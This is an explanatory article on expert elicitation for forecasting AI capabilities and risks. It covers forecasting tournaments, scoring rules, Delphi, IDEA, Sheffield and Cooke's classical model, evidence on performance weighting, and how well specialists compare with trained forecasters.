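# Expert elicitation of AI capability and risk estimates

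## What expert elicitation is and how its probabilities are judged

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking informed people for probabilities or ranges of values, using a fixed, documented procedure. Organisations use it when a decision requires a number that nobody has the data to calculate. This is often the case for questions about artificial intelligence (AI), such as when AI systems will be able to do most human work or how likely they are to cause a disaster.

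From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were subject specialists and superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. The median answer was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other much, despite four months of discussion and prizes for good reasoning. No data yet show which group is closer to the truth, and Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, expects that to remain so for many decades.

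### How elicitation works and who uses it

In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan says the aim is to obtain carefully reasoned judgments about an uncertain quantity from experts in the field, often as a probability distribution. He warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the research.

In a typical exercise, the organisers first write a question precise enough that two people who saw the outcome would agree on the answer. They choose the experts and brief them on the evidence, and each expert then gives a probability or, for a quantity, several percentiles. On some XPT questions, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. Under the Delphi method, the organisers then show everyone the group's anonymous answers and ask again. Other organisers prefer to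 put the experts in a room to work towards one shared distribution. If several answers remain, they are combined, often by taking the median, in a step called aggregation.

Nuclear engineers needed such numbers early. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, put a probability on each and combined these into a total. Such a calculation needs a probability for every smaller failure, including those with hardly any cases on record. European and American teams developed elicitation methods further in the 1990s. According to Cooke in *Building on Foundations*, that work led to a European Union procedures guide in 2000, which standardised the methods.

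During the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, from 1995 to 2018, volcanologists relied on an elicitation procedure that weights experts by their results on test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count it among the key supports for decisions there. *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano* (Tadini et al., 2022) indicates what officials want to know in a volcanic crisis, such as when a particular village will be hit.

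Food safety is a more routine use of elicitation. EFSA, the European Food Safety Authority, uses formal elicitation mainly for quantities that no primary study has measured directly, and wants the uncertainty quantified along with the estimate. For EFSA's *Health and welfare of rabbits farmed in different production systems*, the assessors found too little published research, so they surveyed experts on how often welfare problems occur and how long they last.

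In all these fields, somebody has worked with what is being estimated, or something close to it, but that isn't guaranteed for other topics. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, distinguishes topics that have experts with a basis for prediction from topics that don't, and much of the argument over AI estimates is about which group they belong to.

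Elicitation is easy to confuse with its neighbours. An opinion poll measures what a population thinks, so its quality rests on sampling, and a respondent can hardly be wrong about her own opinion. In an elicitation each answer is an estimate of something outside the respondent's head, and ten people who know the subject may be worth more than ten thousand who don't. (Large surveys of AI researchers sit awkwardly between the two.)

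In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that markets are weak on distant events because a trader's money stays locked up until the question resolves. Trend extrapolation uses no respondents. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. Anyone can extend the trend to make a forecast, but a person still has to judge whether it will hold and whether METR is measuring what matters.

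### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability will happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so if she gives one event 70% and it doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show she made a mistake.

Discrimination is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, and a forecaster can have either skill without the other.

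Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which stated probabilities are closer to 0 or 100% than the outcomes justify. When experts give ranges, overconfidence makes the ranges too narrow. For example, if an expert gives twenty ranges, each meant to contain the true value with 90% probability, about eighteen should contain it. If only eleven do, she was overconfident.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The most common is the Brier score. For *n* questions, let *f*ₖ be the probability stated on question *k*, and let *o*ₖ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

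BS = (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25.

The Brier score is *proper*, which means that a forecaster expects her best score from stating her real belief. If she believes the probability is *q* and writes *f*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*², which rearranges to (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on what she writes, and it is zero when *f* = *q*. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If forecasters are scored on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 70% does better to write 100%, because her expected penalty drops from 0.42 to 0.30.

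In an invented example, Anna forecasts ten events, giving five of them a probability of 90% and the other five 20%. Three of the events she put at 90% happen, and so does one of those she put at 20%. Her squared errors add up to 2.45, which divided by ten gives a Brier score of 0.245. The two events she put at 90% that didn't happen account for 1.62 of the 2.45.

Is that poor calibration or poor discrimination? The score splits into parts that answer the question. Put forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Let group *j* hold *n*ⱼ forecasts at probability *f*ⱼ, let *ō*ⱼ be the share of that group's events that happened, and let *ō* be the share over all the questions, known as the base rate. Then

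BS = (1/*n*) Σ *n*ⱼ(*f*ⱼ − *ō*ⱼ)² − (1/*n*) Σ *n*ⱼ(*ō*ⱼ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first term is the calibration error. The subtracted term is discrimination, which improves the score by lowering it. The remaining term, *ō*(1 − *ō*), depends only on the events.

Anna's 90% events happened 60% of the time, an error of 0.3. Squaring that error and multiplying by one half, because it applies to half her questions, gives a calibration error of 0.045. Her 20% events happened 20% of the time, so they add nothing to it. The two groups' rates of 60% and 20% are each 0.2 away from the base rate of 40%, so her discrimination is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The uncertainty of the events themselves contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Her Brier score is therefore 0.045 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.245.

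Ben knows the base rate and, unlike Anna, writes 40% for all ten questions. Clara sorts the questions as Anna does but writes 60% where Anna wrote 90%.

| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% five times, 20% five times | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.245 |
| Ben | 40% ten times | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Clara | 60% five times, 20% five times | 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

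Ben is perfectly calibrated but tells his client nothing about which events to prepare for. He still scores better than Anna, who does know something, because her overconfidence worsens her score slightly more than her knowledge improves it. Because being well calibrated is not much of an achievement on its own, forecasters often report a skill score, 1 − BS/[*ō*(1 − *ō*)], which measures improvement over Ben's strategy. *Expert Elicitation Case Histories* (Aspinall, 2013) presents the measure in connection with the Montserrat volcano. Clara's skill is about 0.17, Ben's is zero by definition, and Anna's is slightly negative.

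The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

LS = −(1/*n*) Σ [*o*ₖ ln *f*ₖ + (1 − *o*ₖ) ln(1 − *f*ₖ)]

The logarithmic score is also proper, and lower is again better. It differs from the Brier score mostly at the extremes. When an event fails to happen after a forecast of 90%, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the logarithmic penalty is about 2.3. After a forecast of 99.9%, the Brier penalty is just under its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty is 6.9. After a forecast of 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. The choice of rule matters a lot for rare disasters, where the whole dispute may be over whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

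### What can be scored, and when

All of this needs outcomes, and the things people ask about AI differ enormously in when they supply them.

If organisers ask what the best AI system will score next year on a benchmark, a fixed test that developers use to compare systems, they can grade the answers next year. Only short-run questions like this, on AI and other subjects, have been scorable so far in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 of the 172 questions as resolved, with the next wave due in 2030. Because a year of fast progress lifts many benchmarks together, ten benchmark questions may amount to far fewer than ten independent tests.

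Forecasts of when a broad capability will arrive are harder to judge. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A forecaster who gives a probability for each of several deadlines can receive a partial grade as each one passes. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, that counts against a forecaster who gave it a 60% chance by then, but is very little evidence about one who gave it 5%. Because AGI would arrive only once, its arrival could be used to rank forecasters but not to establish that any of them was calibrated. Sarma and colleagues list the absence of resolved AGI forecasts first among the obstacles to judging calibration. People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. One XPT question avoided this problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that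 AGI exists.

Forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes are especially hard to judge. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field in which feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. If humanity survives to 2100, the earlier forecasts of 3% and 0.38% will receive Brier penalties of 0.0009 and about 0.00001, both nearly perfect scores. A hundred independent cases of the same kind would begin to show the difference, since the chance of seeing no catastrophe in all of them is about 5% at a true rate of 3% and about 68% at 0.38%. But there is only one case, and nobody will be left to score the forecasts if the catastrophe happens.

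The XPT organisers used reciprocal scoring as a stand-in for accuracy on questions beyond 2030. It grades participants on how well they predict other participants' forecasts. These scores can be calculated immediately, but they directly measure knowledge of other people's opinions, and Hadshar concedes that there isn't enough evidence to link them to long-range accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* sets out a slower plan to compare the same people's accuracy on questions that resolve around 2024, 2030 and 2050.

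### Why AI is a hard case

Most of the AI estimates discussed below come from three exercises. The research group AI Impacts first ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. In it, AI researchers estimate when machines will reach various levels of ability and how good or bad the results will be. In the XPT, held in 2022, specialists and superforecasters worked on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and repeatedly surveys its panel of experts about AI's abilities, adoption and effects.

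All three had to cope with a shortage of suitable people. Participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues thought that meaningful risk estimates need experts who know both a domain, such as cyberattacks, and the state of AI development, and that such people are rare. AI also changes while the questionnaires are out. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025. Many of those who know most about AI also have something to gain or lose, whereas a volcanologist on Montserrat had no financial stake in the volcano. For example, much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research comes from researchers at the laboratories, who have reasons to exaggerate the effect.

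Some people, including Cooke and colleagues, would address these difficulties by testing the experts on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well. Others would rather rely on trained forecasters, whose records on past questions can at least be checked. Still others think the probabilities are worth collecting as evidence of what a field believes, but are a poor guide to what will happen.

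## The case for testing experts and weighting them by the results

Cooke and others who favour testing have good reason to check experts against known values before relying on them, as an engineer checks a measuring instrument. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 professional studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for 580 quantities from their own fields, and compared those ranges with the true values. About three-quarters of the experts, all of whom the organisers had vetted as experts, did so badly that a standard statistical test would reject their probabilities at the 5% level.

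Experts on the same panel also differ a great deal. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically several hundred thousand times the worst expert's, though the score is unusually sensitive, as the worked example below shows. An organiser who doesn't test the panel has to average good experts with bad ones, or guess from their CVs which are which.

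People in this tradition agree that elicitation needs a strict procedure, but they disagree about how to combine many answers into one and how much to rely on a formula.

### Three ways of questioning a group

The oldest procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same briefing, and each expert works alone and returns an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the group agrees, where it disagrees and what the outliers argue. The experts then revise their estimates, again alone, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much. Because the arguments are anonymous, a junior researcher gets the same hearing as a professor.

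Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and that each specialist may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The experts' answers also tend to converge over the rounds, which may only mean that some of them have given in to the others. Colson, Adhikari and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, complain that Delphi studies and committees try to remove uncertainty by forcing agreement. That is a little harsh on Delphi, since a facilitator can stop while the experts still disagree and report the disagreement.

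Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. The group then sees the anonymous answers and discusses them, with a facilitator who asks for evidence but doesn't press for agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these with a formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adopted the protocol for estimating harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

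Under IDEA, an expert estimates a quantity in four steps. She states the lowest plausible value, the highest, her best guess, and how confident she is that the truth lies between the first two. She gives the extremes first so that she doesn't fix on a best guess and add a little on either side. She also chooses her own level of confidence, which many people find easier than working out a 90% range.

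Since experts choose different confidence levels, the organisers stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert gives 20 as the lowest value, 60 as the highest and 30 as her best guess, and is 60% confident that the true value lies in that range. To get a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distances from her best guess, 10 below and 30 above, by 90/60. The new range runs from 15 to 75. This method assumes that ranges grow in proportion to confidence, which is convenient but may not match how people think.

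The Sheffield framework, which Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley designed, aims for a single distribution that the whole group can accept. The experts meet with a trained facilitator, and each first writes down private judgments, typically a plausible range, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows everyone the curves, and the experts explain why they differ. The facilitator then asks them to agree on what an impartial observer who had listened to the whole discussion would reasonably think, even if their own beliefs still differ. The discussion makes fuller use of the experts' reasoning than a formula can, but a senior or talkative participant may shift the result, so a lot depends on the facilitator.

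A group can follow any of these procedures faithfully and still be wrong. The organisers need questions with known answers to find out how good the group's answers are, and Cooke built his method around such questions.

### Cooke's classical model

The "classical model" is named by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. Each expert answers the client's questions and also a number of seed questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For every question, the expert gives three values, her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, an even chance that it lies below the second, and a 5% chance that it lies above the third.

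The three values divide the scale into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into the bins in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts where the *N* true values actually fell and writes the shares as *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄). Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the gap between the two with a quantity called relative entropy:

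I(*s* | *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

It is zero when *s* and *p* agree and grows as they move apart. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent of one another, 2*N* × I(*s* | *p*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve that statisticians use to judge how well data fit a hypothesis. The calibration score is the p-value of that test:

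Cal = Prob(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × I(*s* | *p*))

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a higher score is better, unlike the calibration error in the Brier score. Colson and Cooke prefer to call it "statistical accuracy" because engineers who hear "calibration" tend to think someone will adjust the experts' answers.

In an invented example, Dora, Emil and Fay each answer ten seed questions. For Dora, one true value falls in the lowest bin, four fall in each of the middle bins and one falls in the highest. Then

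I = 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444

Multiplying by 2*N* = 20 gives 0.89, and the p-value is about 0.83, the highest score possible on ten seeds. An expert whose 90% ranges contained all ten true values, five on each side of her medians, would score only about 0.55, because 90% ranges should contain about nine of the ten.

Fay's true values fall 4, 1, 1, 4. For her

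I = 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) ≈ 1.6636 − 0.3008 = 1.3627

The test statistic is 27.3 and the score is about 0.000005. Emil's true values fall 2, 3, 3, 2, which gives him about 0.10.

Like Ben in the earlier example, an expert can be well calibrated and know very little. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question the analyst sets a background range that covers all the experts' values, and the true one if it is available, with a margin at each end. Someone who knew nothing would spread her probability evenly over this range (or evenly on a logarithmic scale, if the quantity could span several orders of magnitude). The information score measures how far the expert's own distribution departs from that even spread. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the background range that lies in bin *i*, the score for one question is

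Inf = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

and the analyst averages it over the questions. Suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100. Dora's three values are 20, 40 and 80, which give her an information score of 0.28. Emil states 30, 40 and 60 and gets 0.85. Fay states 35, 40 and 45 and gets 1.76. For simplicity, let each of them earn the same information score on every question.

An expert's weight is the product of her two scores, unless her calibration score is below a cut-off α, in which case she gets no weight:

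*w* = Cal × Inf if Cal ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

| Expert | True values per bin | 2*N* × I | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Share of weight with no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 73% |
| Emil | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.086 | 27% |
| Fay | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 | 1.76 | 0.000009 | 0.003% |

Fay's ranges are a sixth as wide as Dora's, so her information score is about six times as high, but Dora's calibration score is more than 150,000 times as high as Fay's. Cooke intended calibration to largely determine the experts' weights, and information to separate experts who are about equally well calibrated, so nobody can gain much weight just by giving narrow ranges.

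Emil's 90% ranges contained only six of ten true values, yet he still gets over a quarter of the weight. With ten seeds, the test can't reliably distinguish an expert this poorly calibrated from a good one. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculated that an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time in the long run will outscore a perfectly calibrated colleague 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% of the time with ten.

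The analyst chooses the cut-off by trying different levels and keeping the one at which the combined answer scores best on the seeds. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Aspinall, who has run many of the studies, prefers a cut-off low enough to give every expert some weight. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, says Aspinall's approach doesn't really fit the theory but has worked well in practice.

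Finally, the analyst uses the weights to average the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their quantiles instead is a common mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and lies outside both. Averaging the distributions keeps probability in both ranges. Cooke and colleagues describe a case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of American ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. Their medians averaged 533, while the medians of the averaged distributions came close to the true figure of 200.

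The cut-off also makes the weights proper, meaning that experts can expect the highest weight in the long run if they state what they believe. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether experts also have an incentive to be honest on each question. Cooke answered that rewarding individual answers is a different goal from finding statistically accurate experts, and illustrated the difference with an example of two weather forecasters.

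Suppose two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, with a hundred days each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It rains on 5% of the first forecaster's 5% days, 15% of his 15% days and so on. It never rains on the days the second forecaster put at 45% or below, and always rains on the days he put at 55% or above. The first is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.17. The second is badly calibrated but has a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.08, because his forecasts perfectly separate rainy days from dry ones. Cooke takes this as a reason not to choose experts by such scores, since a client who takes the second forecaster's 45% at face value will be misled. The second forecaster is still more useful to someone who only wants to know whether it will rain. Forecasting tournaments often use Brier scores, so they can rank experts differently from Cooke's approach.

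### Whether the weights help on new questions

Colson and Cooke's 33 studies date from 2006 to 2015 and cover subjects as different as air traffic control, volcanoes and the spread of Asian carp. In 32 of them, the performance-weighted combination beat a plain average of the experts. But this comparison uses the same seeds to set the weights and to judge them. Analysts rarely learn the answers to the other questions, which are the ones the client cares about, so researchers have held back some of the seeds, computed weights from the rest, and tested the weighted combination on those held back.

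Clemen was the first to test the weights by removing one seed question at a time, and he found that they had no significant advantage over the plain average. He compared the plain average to an index fund, which he said stock-market gurus never seem able to beat. Cooke replied that a winemaker can blend different grapes into an excellent wine, but nobody expects to improve wine by mixing bottles.

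He also objected on statistical grounds that Clemen's kind of test predicts each seed with a combination tilted towards whichever expert did worse on that seed. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. Weighted by how well they fit the data, the two experts get equal weight, and together they give heads 50%. Now remove one tail. The first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combination gives heads 68%. The test would then score that combination on the missing tail, to which it gives only 32%. Removing a head has the reverse effect. In this example, the tilt cuts the combination's likelihood over ten tosses to about a hundredth of what it should be.

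Later tests held back larger groups of seeds. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, whose results Colson and Cooke report, went through every possible split.

| Test | Seeds held back | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | About 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
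| Cooke and colleagues | About 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

The last two rows overlap, because the 49 studies are an extension of the 33. Even so, if the weights made no difference, the chance of 26 or more wins in 33 would be about one in a thousand, and the chance of 42 or more in 49 would be far smaller. Cooke took part in three of the five tests, but Clemen's and Eggstaff's results lean in favor of the weights too. Lin and Cheng ran two analyses, removing one seed at a time as Clemen had. The weights did significantly better in the first, and the second found no significant difference.

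Apart from some side comparisons, these tests score each combination by the product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, the plain average does better. In the 49 studies, its mean calibration score on held-back seeds was 0.54, against 0.43 for the weighted combination. A perfectly calibrated source would average about 0.5, so both are respectable. The weighted combination wins because it is more informative, by a factor of about two in the 33 studies, which corresponds roughly to 90% ranges half as wide. Giving up some calibration for narrower ranges is probably a good trade for an agency deciding where to send its food inspectors. Someone worried about the extreme end of a distribution, as many people who ask about AI are, may prefer the plain average's wider ranges.

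Performance weights account for only part of the improvement in best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that the simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of an unweighted average of whole distributions. Most of the gain therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and averaging the resulting distributions, which an organiser can do without seed questions.

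Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts could be due to luck, such as one being tired or another getting unfamiliar questions. They randomly reassigned each panel's answers to imaginary experts 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the scrambled panels in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

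This is good evidence that some people are better than others at answering seed questions. It is less certain that the same people are better at the client's questions, because all these tests use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others. The case for applying the weights to the client's questions depends on how closely the seed questions resemble them.

Performance weighting also helps less when even the best expert is poorly calibrated. In one of the 33 studies, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, the best expert had a calibration score of 0.03, and the performance-weighted combination scored lower than the plain average however many seeds Colson and Cooke used to set the weights. Across all the studies, the weighted combination's score on held-back seeds was typically 1.54 times that of the plain average when the best expert's calibration score was above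 0.05, and 1.14 times when it was below.

### Experts in the first weeks of a pandemic

An epidemic in its early weeks is a closer parallel to AI than carp or ice sheets, which change slowly enough for experts to learn about them. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public. Two questions asked how many people in the country would have caught COVID-19, and how many would have died of it, by the end of the year. The other two asked about the death rate among people infected, in Britain and worldwide. Participants gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

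The median expert expected 30,000 deaths, but the official count was 75,346. Depending on the question, between 36% and 57% of the experts' ranges contained the outcome, while well-calibrated ranges would have contained it 75% of the time. Experts who answered every question gave an average of 1.8 correct ranges out of four, instead of the expected three. The public did much worse, with a median forecast of 20,000 deaths and ranges that contained the outcome between 8% and 20% of the time. Even among those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, the figure was only 10% to 27%.

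Knowing the subject evidently helped the experts a lot, but they were still badly overconfident. However, they were volunteers from social media who had no briefing, discussion or practice questions. Recchia and colleagues also asked for the best guess before the range, which reverses the order in IDEA, and acknowledge that this may have made the ranges too narrow. The four questions are also related, so one mistake about the epidemic could make several answers wrong. The survey is therefore better evidence of how experts perform without structured procedures than of how well those procedures work.

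Infectious disease modellers also struggled, even over much shorter periods. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed American modellers 13 times between February and May 2020 and averaged their distributions with equal weights. According to Recchia and colleagues, the 18 modellers surveyed in mid-March gave a combined 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500 reported cases by 29 March, but the count was 139,061. The same survey's 80% range for American deaths by the end of the year was 195,000 to 1.2 million, which contained the eventual figure of about 380,000. One or two seed questions are not enough to judge experts, since these modellers would have seemed useless if tested only on the March cases and rather good if tested only on the deaths.

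### Finding seed questions for AI

Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food to the Burden of Disease*, describe the ideal seed as a question whose answer nobody knows at the time but everyone can check later. A seed should also be close to what the client wants to know. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator took seeds from past changes in food prices and used them to weight forecasts of future changes.

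For questions about AI's abilities, organisers can come near this ideal. They could ask what the best system will score on a particular benchmark in three months, or how long a task METR will find it can complete, and then wait for the results. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes the same arrangement for drug resistance, where some answers may become available only during the study. By the time the weights are ready, however, the experts may have changed their minds about AI.

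Old results would be faster to use, but people who follow the field remember them, and anyone can look them up. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for unpublished measurements. AI laboratories and government testing institutes have many from tests on unreleased systems. An expert from the laboratory that ran the test would have to skip the question, and excluding everyone with inside knowledge could leave a small panel.

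The calibration score assumes independent seeds, so benchmark scores that rise together are a particular problem. Suppose Dora forecasts ten benchmark scores, and AI advances faster that year than she expected. Nine of the true values fall between her median and her 95% value, and one falls above her 95% value. Her 90% ranges have caught nine out of ten, as they should, but all ten values lie above her medians, and her calibration score is about 0.003. The formula counts ten separate errors, when she has arguably made one, which was to underestimate the speed of AI that year. A colleague who always expects rapid progress will look like an excellent forecaster. Organisers could reduce the problem by adding other kinds of seeds, such as chip shipments, prices, business adoption or reported incidents, and by spreading them over several years.

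It is less clear that skill at forecasting benchmarks helps with questions about harm. Murray and colleagues break the risk from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Someone who is good at predicting benchmark scores may have an advantage in estimating the chance of success, but has no obvious advantage in estimating the number of attackers or what a hospital loses when its computers go down. Seeds for those estimates would have to come from crime figures and insurance claims, and other people might do best on them. An organiser could test and weight the experts separately for each part of the calculation, but this multiplies the number of seeds needed, and Murray and colleagues say there is little data on harm that anyone can link directly to AI.

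Lorenz and Fritz tried something close to benchmark seeds, though their panellists were language models playing the part of experts. They hid known results from three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked the panel to estimate each one from the others. With the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by about five or six percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. But across the five models they tried, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. On one of the benchmarks, the estimates were least accurate when the hidden system was stronger than every system the panel could see, which is always the position of anyone forecasting the next generation of AI.

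For questions about actual attacks, Lorenz and Fritz had no true values and could only compare their panels with human ones. The two sets of panels agreed on most quantities. Across the three human studies they reproduced, one of them on sea-level rise, the largest differences were on distant extrapolations and open-ended counts. Good benchmark results therefore covered the part of the problem where the evidence was already strongest. For the sea-level study, they used Cooke's method of combining distributions but weighted every panellist equally.

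None of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies was about AI, so the evidence for performance weights comes from other fields. The weights would be based on the least evidence for AI's most serious risks, because no past event resembles human extinction closely enough to supply a seed question. The classical model also usually tests whether experts can give sensible ranges for quantities, which provides little evidence of how well they judge very small probabilities, such as the disputed probabilities of extinction.

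The method also takes a lot of work. Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Cooke and colleagues want experts to answer in interviews or supervised sessions, and advise against sending a questionnaire to many people and hoping enough reply, much as ESPAI does. Cooke and colleagues say that, in their experience, the hardest part is finding analysts who understand the statistics well enough to explain them to both the experts and the client.

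Seed questions would still be worth including for AI panels, mainly to identify bad experts. If an expert's 90% ranges for the next six months contain only three of ten outcomes, and the seeds come from different parts of the field, there seems little reason to trust her ranges for 2040. Passing the test is weaker evidence that her long-range forecasts are reliable, because forecasting 2040 may require different skills. Seeds could also help answer Morgan's question of whether a topic has any experts with a basis for prediction. If nobody on a panel can beat a simple extrapolation of the trend over six months, reweighting the panel is unlikely to help, and the organisers might do better to publish the extrapolation.

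## The case for trained forecasters over subject specialists

Cooke and his colleagues start with specialists and test them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, prefers to start with people who have already shown that they can forecast, and let them read up on the subject. He developed this approach with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The economist Ezra Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute have since applied it to AI.

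Proponents argue that some people are consistently better than others at estimating the probabilities of events, and that an organiser can find them by scoring their forecasts. The skill isn't tied to one subject, so someone who forecasts elections and bond yields well will probably forecast AI well too, after some reading. Specialists often lack this skill because their careers reward deep knowledge and original arguments, and hardly anyone checks their predictions. If all of this is right, a client with a question about AI should give more weight to proven forecasters than to AI researchers, even though the researchers know far more about AI.

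### Political experts and talented amateurs

The claim about specialists rests largely on a study that Tetlock began in the 1980s and published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from them over nearly two decades. They typically estimated how likely something, such as a country's defence spending, was to stay about the same, rise or fall. Many of the forecasts were for one to five years ahead.

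The average expert did about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. About 15% of the outcomes that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. Simple rules that extended the recent trend were more accurate than the experts. Experts did no better in their own field than experts from other fields did, although both groups did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing. Some knowledge of politics evidently helps, but further knowledge soon stops improving accuracy. The experts were most accurate when forecasting one year ahead, and their accuracy was close to chance at three to five years.

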